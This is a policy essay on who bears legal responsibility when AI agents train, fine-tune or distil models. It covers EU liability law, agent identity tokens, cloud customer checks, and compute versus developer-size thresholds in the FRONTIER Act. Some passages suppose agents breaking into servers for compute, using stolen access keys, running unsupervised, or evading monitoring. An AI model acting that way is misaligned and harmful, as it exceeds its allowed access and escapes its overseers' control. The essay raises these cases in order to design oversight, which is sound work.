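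A victim who cannot identify a manufacturer or another responsible business in the EU can ask a distributor to name one. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself. This probably does not apply to a library of free models, because the directive's rule for online platforms covers sites where consumers make contracts with traders. EU countries may set up compensation schemes for victims who have nobody to sue, but they do not have to.

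Negligence law is more flexible because it can apply to anyone who fails to take reasonable care, not only to providers. Suppose the student gives her agent a payment card and no spending limit, then goes on holiday, and the agent breaks into a small firm's servers to get more processors. The firm would argue that she should have foreseen something like this, because researchers have already documented agents using other people's access keys. She would reply that a hobbyist cannot be expected to follow research on AI agents. A court would probably expect more of a software engineer than of a student who had followed the agent's instructions.

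The maker of the original model can be negligent too, for example by failing to guard against foreseeable misuse or to warn about it. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio case in which the court said that failing to design a product to prevent foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. They think the maker should not generally be liable for faults that come only from how someone else adapted the model. In the EU, national law governs most of these claims, and the Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a directive on AI liability. Victims still have to find the person they want to sue.

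### Ways to find a responsible person

The transparency guidelines contain the most direct rule. An agent that may interact with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the agent's provider cannot tell in advance whether it will interact with people, the provider must design it to identify itself whenever interaction is reasonably likely. Mayer Brown notes that this duty may be broader than companies expected. It may also go beyond the Act, which only requires that people know they are interacting with an AI. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could reject the requirement to disclose on whose behalf the agent is acting.

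An agent that trains models can do most of its work without triggering this rule. The guidelines exclude exchanges between machines whose output is not meant to reach a person, and this exclusion would cover an agent renting a processor or starting a training job through an API. If the cloud company's support staff wrote to the agent, the agent would have to say whom it worked for. The rule also depends on the agent's provider, and a person who wants to hide can build an agent from open-source parts and leave out the disclosure.

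An agent identifier would work between machines as well. Tobin South and colleagues describe one design in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). A person first logs in with a service that can identify them. The service then issues a signed digital token that links the agent to the person and lists what the agent may do. A cloud company can check the signature before renting out a processor, and a model library can check it before accepting an upload. If the token expires after a month, a forgotten agent loses its access unless somebody renews the token, which would solve much of the problem with agents that nobody is watching. However, an agent with a stolen token would appear to belong to the person whose token was stolen. The library would not need to publish the person's name, which would protect hobbyists who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

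Identifiers help only if the companies that rent out computing power insist on them. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It did not finalise the rule before the administration changed a year later.

Under a newer US rule on remote access to chips, companies have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. To comply, a data centre has to find out who its large customers are, and its records could later help identify an agent's deployer. But the rule is about Chinese companies' access to chips, so it gives a data centre little reason to ask whether a US customer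 has lost track of an agent.

Checks on large customers are also easy to evade by dividing a training run among several cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how this could keep each part below a reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up deposits. The cloud companies would have to compare records to notice, but they are competitors and have duties to protect their customers' privacy.

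Still, the best way to find a person behind a large run is to trace the payment. At the prices assumed above, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $11 million and 10²⁶ about $110 million, and an agent would have trouble spending that much without a bank, cloud company or theft victim noticing. Small runs are much harder to police. Ten hours on one processor costs $20, and checking every customer who spends that much would burden millions of people to find a few abandoned agents. A training run without an owner is therefore most likely to be small, and the AI Act would have placed few duties on its owner anyway.

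## Would it work better to regulate the developer than each model?

Most rules so far are model-based, meaning duties depend on whether a particular model crosses a threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Under developer-based rules, duties depend on a company's size, usually measured by revenue or spending, and cover its AI development as a whole.

The choice matters little for a company that trains two models a year. But suppose an AI company has one frontier model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and its agents use it to produce 300 new models a month. A hundred are fine-tuned copies. The other 200 are students with 8 billion weights, each trained from random weights on 2 trillion tokens of the frontier model's output:

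6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.6 × 10²² FLOP.

Under the US state laws, the fine-tuned copies are frontier models because the compute used to train the original counts toward their total. In the EU, they are the same model as the original. Each student, if it counts as a new model, falls below every threshold, even the EU's 10²³ FLOP. Training all the students takes about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month, nearly twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but no law adds up the compute across them.

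### The case for regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the best-known argument for regulating the developer rather than each model. Dean Ball co-wrote it before he joined the White House's science office. Its sample law would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

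They argue that compute thresholds force lawmakers to settle too many technical questions in advance. In one of their examples, a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model with too little compute to reach the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model is covered because a covered model helped design it, whether it matters if people contributed many of the ideas, and how to treat a third model designed by the second. States could answer differently, and companies could arrange their training to suit the answers. Under a developer-based rule, the company is covered whatever the answers are.

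The same goes for deciding when a changed model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether or not anyone calls the result a new model. The company in the example could file one report on all 300 models.

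They also compare AI with medicines and banking. US drug regulation applies mainly to individual products, because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. Financial regulation often applies to the institution, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. An AI company whose agents retrain its models every night is more like a bank. If one of those agents is misaligned and also helps monitor the company's security, a test of any single model could miss the problem.

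This argument is strong when agents work inside an AI company, because the doubts in that case are about which models count. But a general duty to report doesn't guarantee that the company will examine every model closely. If one of the 200 students is unusually good at finding security flaws, the company will report it only if somebody tested that student.

### What a size test would miss

Small firms can make dangerous models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier might one day help people make biological weapons, and that developer-based rules would then be inadequate. They admit they "do not have any very good answer" to this, though they recommend heavy investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient. Agents hasten the problem by making development cheaper. Mirendil's one-researcher coding model cost less than $10 million, which is under a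 hundredth of the spending figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that AI development was relatively easy to follow when it relied on huge pre-training runs, because regulators could track the scarce compute and energy that companies needed. A spending test depends on much the same conditions. If agents find ways to train capable models cheaply, spending will become a worse guide to risk, just as training compute has.

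Distillation shows the limits of a size test most clearly. If a small firm buys 2 trillion tokens of the frontier model's output and trains a student identical to the large company's, the size test covers only the large company's student.

A large company might also split its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as the common-control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be obvious among so few frontier companies. Their reply is probably right about subsidiaries but less convincing for independent contractors. A contractor whose agents do most of the work needs few staff and could train student models for a fee without being under the large company's control.

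A size test also does not cover hobbyists, volunteer collectives or an agent still running after the firm that started it has closed, because none of them has a large company's revenue or budget.

### How the laws combine the two approaches

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already combine a compute threshold with a revenue test. The federal FRONTIER Act bill adds a test of development spending. In the table, every developer must also have trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations.

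| Law or bill | Developer | Money test | Main duties at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework and summaries of internal-use assessments |
| FRONTIER Act | Any | None | Transparency and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending over 36 months | Published safety framework, annual audit and registration |
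| FRONTIER Act | Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The spending test was added late. The June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), used only annual revenue, with thresholds of $50 million and $500 million. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte praised the change for sparing smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

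The bill counts spending on training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, whether agents or engineers do the work. With H100s still at $2 an hour and running at half their peak speed, the company's 200 students cost about $21 million a month, or $770 million over 36 months. Training the frontier model cost about $220 million more. Salaries would bring the company's total spending above $1 billion, even though no student cost much more than $100,000.

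However, a company counts as a large developer under the bill only if it meets both the spending and revenue tests. One that spends $5 billion and sells almost nothing would not qualify, even if it used its agents entirely to build successors. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law has no revenue test, so it would cover that company.

Another weakness of the bill in this example is that most of its duties concern the developer's *frontier models*, although its money tests concern the developer itself. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a large developer's safety framework must apply to each of its frontier models, and a catastrophic risk must involve an incident with one. The 200 students are not frontier models, so the company could leave them out of its framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a better compromise, in which a developer that trains one model above a compute threshold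 becomes subject to rules covering all its risky activities.

The thresholds could also become too high to cover some dangerous models. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. That limit makes sense if computing power gets cheaper and ordinary companies start to reach the thresholds, but less sense if agents learn to train equally dangerous models with less compute and money.

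The bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending together to prevent companies from splitting themselves up. But it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary the company owns directly. It looks like a drafting mistake that Congress could easily correct.

### Modifications, assessments and emergency orders

Under the bill, a developer would have to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a model with a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing weights, adding a feature and enabling a new kind of fine-tuning. So if an agent retrains a model overnight and customers keep using it in the same way, the change may not qualify, even if the model has become much more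 capable. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write detailed criteria, and could fix this by including changes in capability.

The independent assessments are better suited to agents' work. A very large developer would have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to examine its framework, governance and monitoring, including the risks from internal use. The assessor would have access on request to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. That is a long interval for a company that produces 1,800 models in that time, but the assessor would have to send a further report within seven days if it determined that new capabilities had invalidated an earlier favourable finding.

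The bill's strongest provisions on lineage are its emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless renewed. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

An order would normally extend to every model made by changing the original's weights, including by merging, so it would cover all 100 of the company's fine-tuned copies without anyone having to decide which are new models. It would also cover models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, but only if the company developed them after receiving the order. The 200 students it had finished the month before would not be covered. The Secretary might try to name them in the order, but they are not frontier models, and the power is limited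 to restricting frontier models.

These orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. They would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and used an agent to fine-tune them.

### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) had five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to consider it in September and wanted to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*,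 2026). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with President Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill's most controversial provision would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks. This would probably displace much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought Congress should not pass the June draft as it stood, but that a similar bill with narrower limits on the states and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

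Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a safety incident, but the bill drops the June draft's section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. This is a serious loss for developer-based regulation, because employees are the main check on what a company leaves out of its reports.

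A different design would leave the detailed rules to a self-regulatory organisation. Lawfare reports that officials in the executive branch are actively considering this. All frontier developers would have to follow the organisation's rules, but they could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. It could probably respond to new training methods faster than Congress. The usual objection is that the industry would come to control it, though careful design can reduce this risk, according to the article.

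No leading bill appears to use automated AI research by itself as a trigger. The FRONTIER Act does not mention it and covers it only through the provisions on internal use. A more direct rule could require large developers to report the share of their model development that agents lead, as Anthropic did when it estimated 26% for August. This would take little effort, because some companies already measure it. But an outside assessor would have to check the method, because companies would otherwise have a reason to choose one that gave a low figure.

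### Rules based on capability, control or a named person

A capability trigger would apply to any model that can do certain dangerous things, regardless of who trained it or how much compute the training took. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a capability-based definition with the private sector. The trigger would cover the student model that finds security flaws, the small firm's identical copy and a model that a runaway agent had uploaded. But it would determine only which models need a responsible provider, not who that provider is in any of the three situations.

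Most of the burden comes from testing. If a thorough test took a specialist one day, the company would need about 14 full-time specialists to test 300 models a month, though agents could do much of the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a capability trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. A size threshold could solve this for large companies by requiring them to test their models, while the capability trigger would determine which models needed further precautions.

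Any agency that defines these capabilities also needs clear authority from Congress. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that US courts no longer defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, and that under the major questions doctrine they now expect Congress to authorise important new regulation clearly.

A legislature could instead presume that whoever controls the compute or the weights is the provider, unless they can show otherwise. If the agent ran inside an AI company, that company would be the provider of all 300 models, and of the unrequested tax model, whether or not anyone there had "initiated" the training.

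The presumption would also work for the insurer if its agent downloaded a model and fine-tuned it on rented processors. The law would have to define control as the authority to start and stop the job, because otherwise the cloud company might count as the provider. Fine-tuning through an API is a harder case, since the insurer orders the job while the model's maker holds the weights. Treating whoever holds the weights as the provider would agree with the Commission's approach and place the duties on the company with more expertise, but it would also make that company responsible for the effects of data it had not chosen.

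The presumption would only sometimes help when an agent has no identifiable deployer. A firm that forgot about its agent would be the provider because it still holds the cloud account. But the victim of a stolen account could rebut the presumption, and the authorities would still have no provider. The main drawback is that small customers could acquire duties without realising it, so the presumption should probably apply only above a minimum amount of compute.

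The third possibility is to require a named person to accept responsibility for every large training run. British banking has a similar system, in which regulators can penalise a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to register three contacts, and its auditor to examine whether senior staff have the power to implement the safety framework. It would not require anyone to accept responsibility for a particular run.

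None of the 300 models in the example involves a large training run, so the rule would have to count a company's total training over a period. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP a month, somebody would have to accept responsibility for the whole programme of student models. A regulator would then know whom to question inside an AI company, though the company would still be the provider. A cloud company could refuse large jobs from customers who didn't name a responsible person. The same check would stop a runaway agent from renting a large cluster openly, but not from using a stolen account whose owner had already registered a name.

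The paperwork would be a small burden. The greater danger is that companies would name a junior engineer to take the blame, so the law should require the named person to have the authority to stop the training run.
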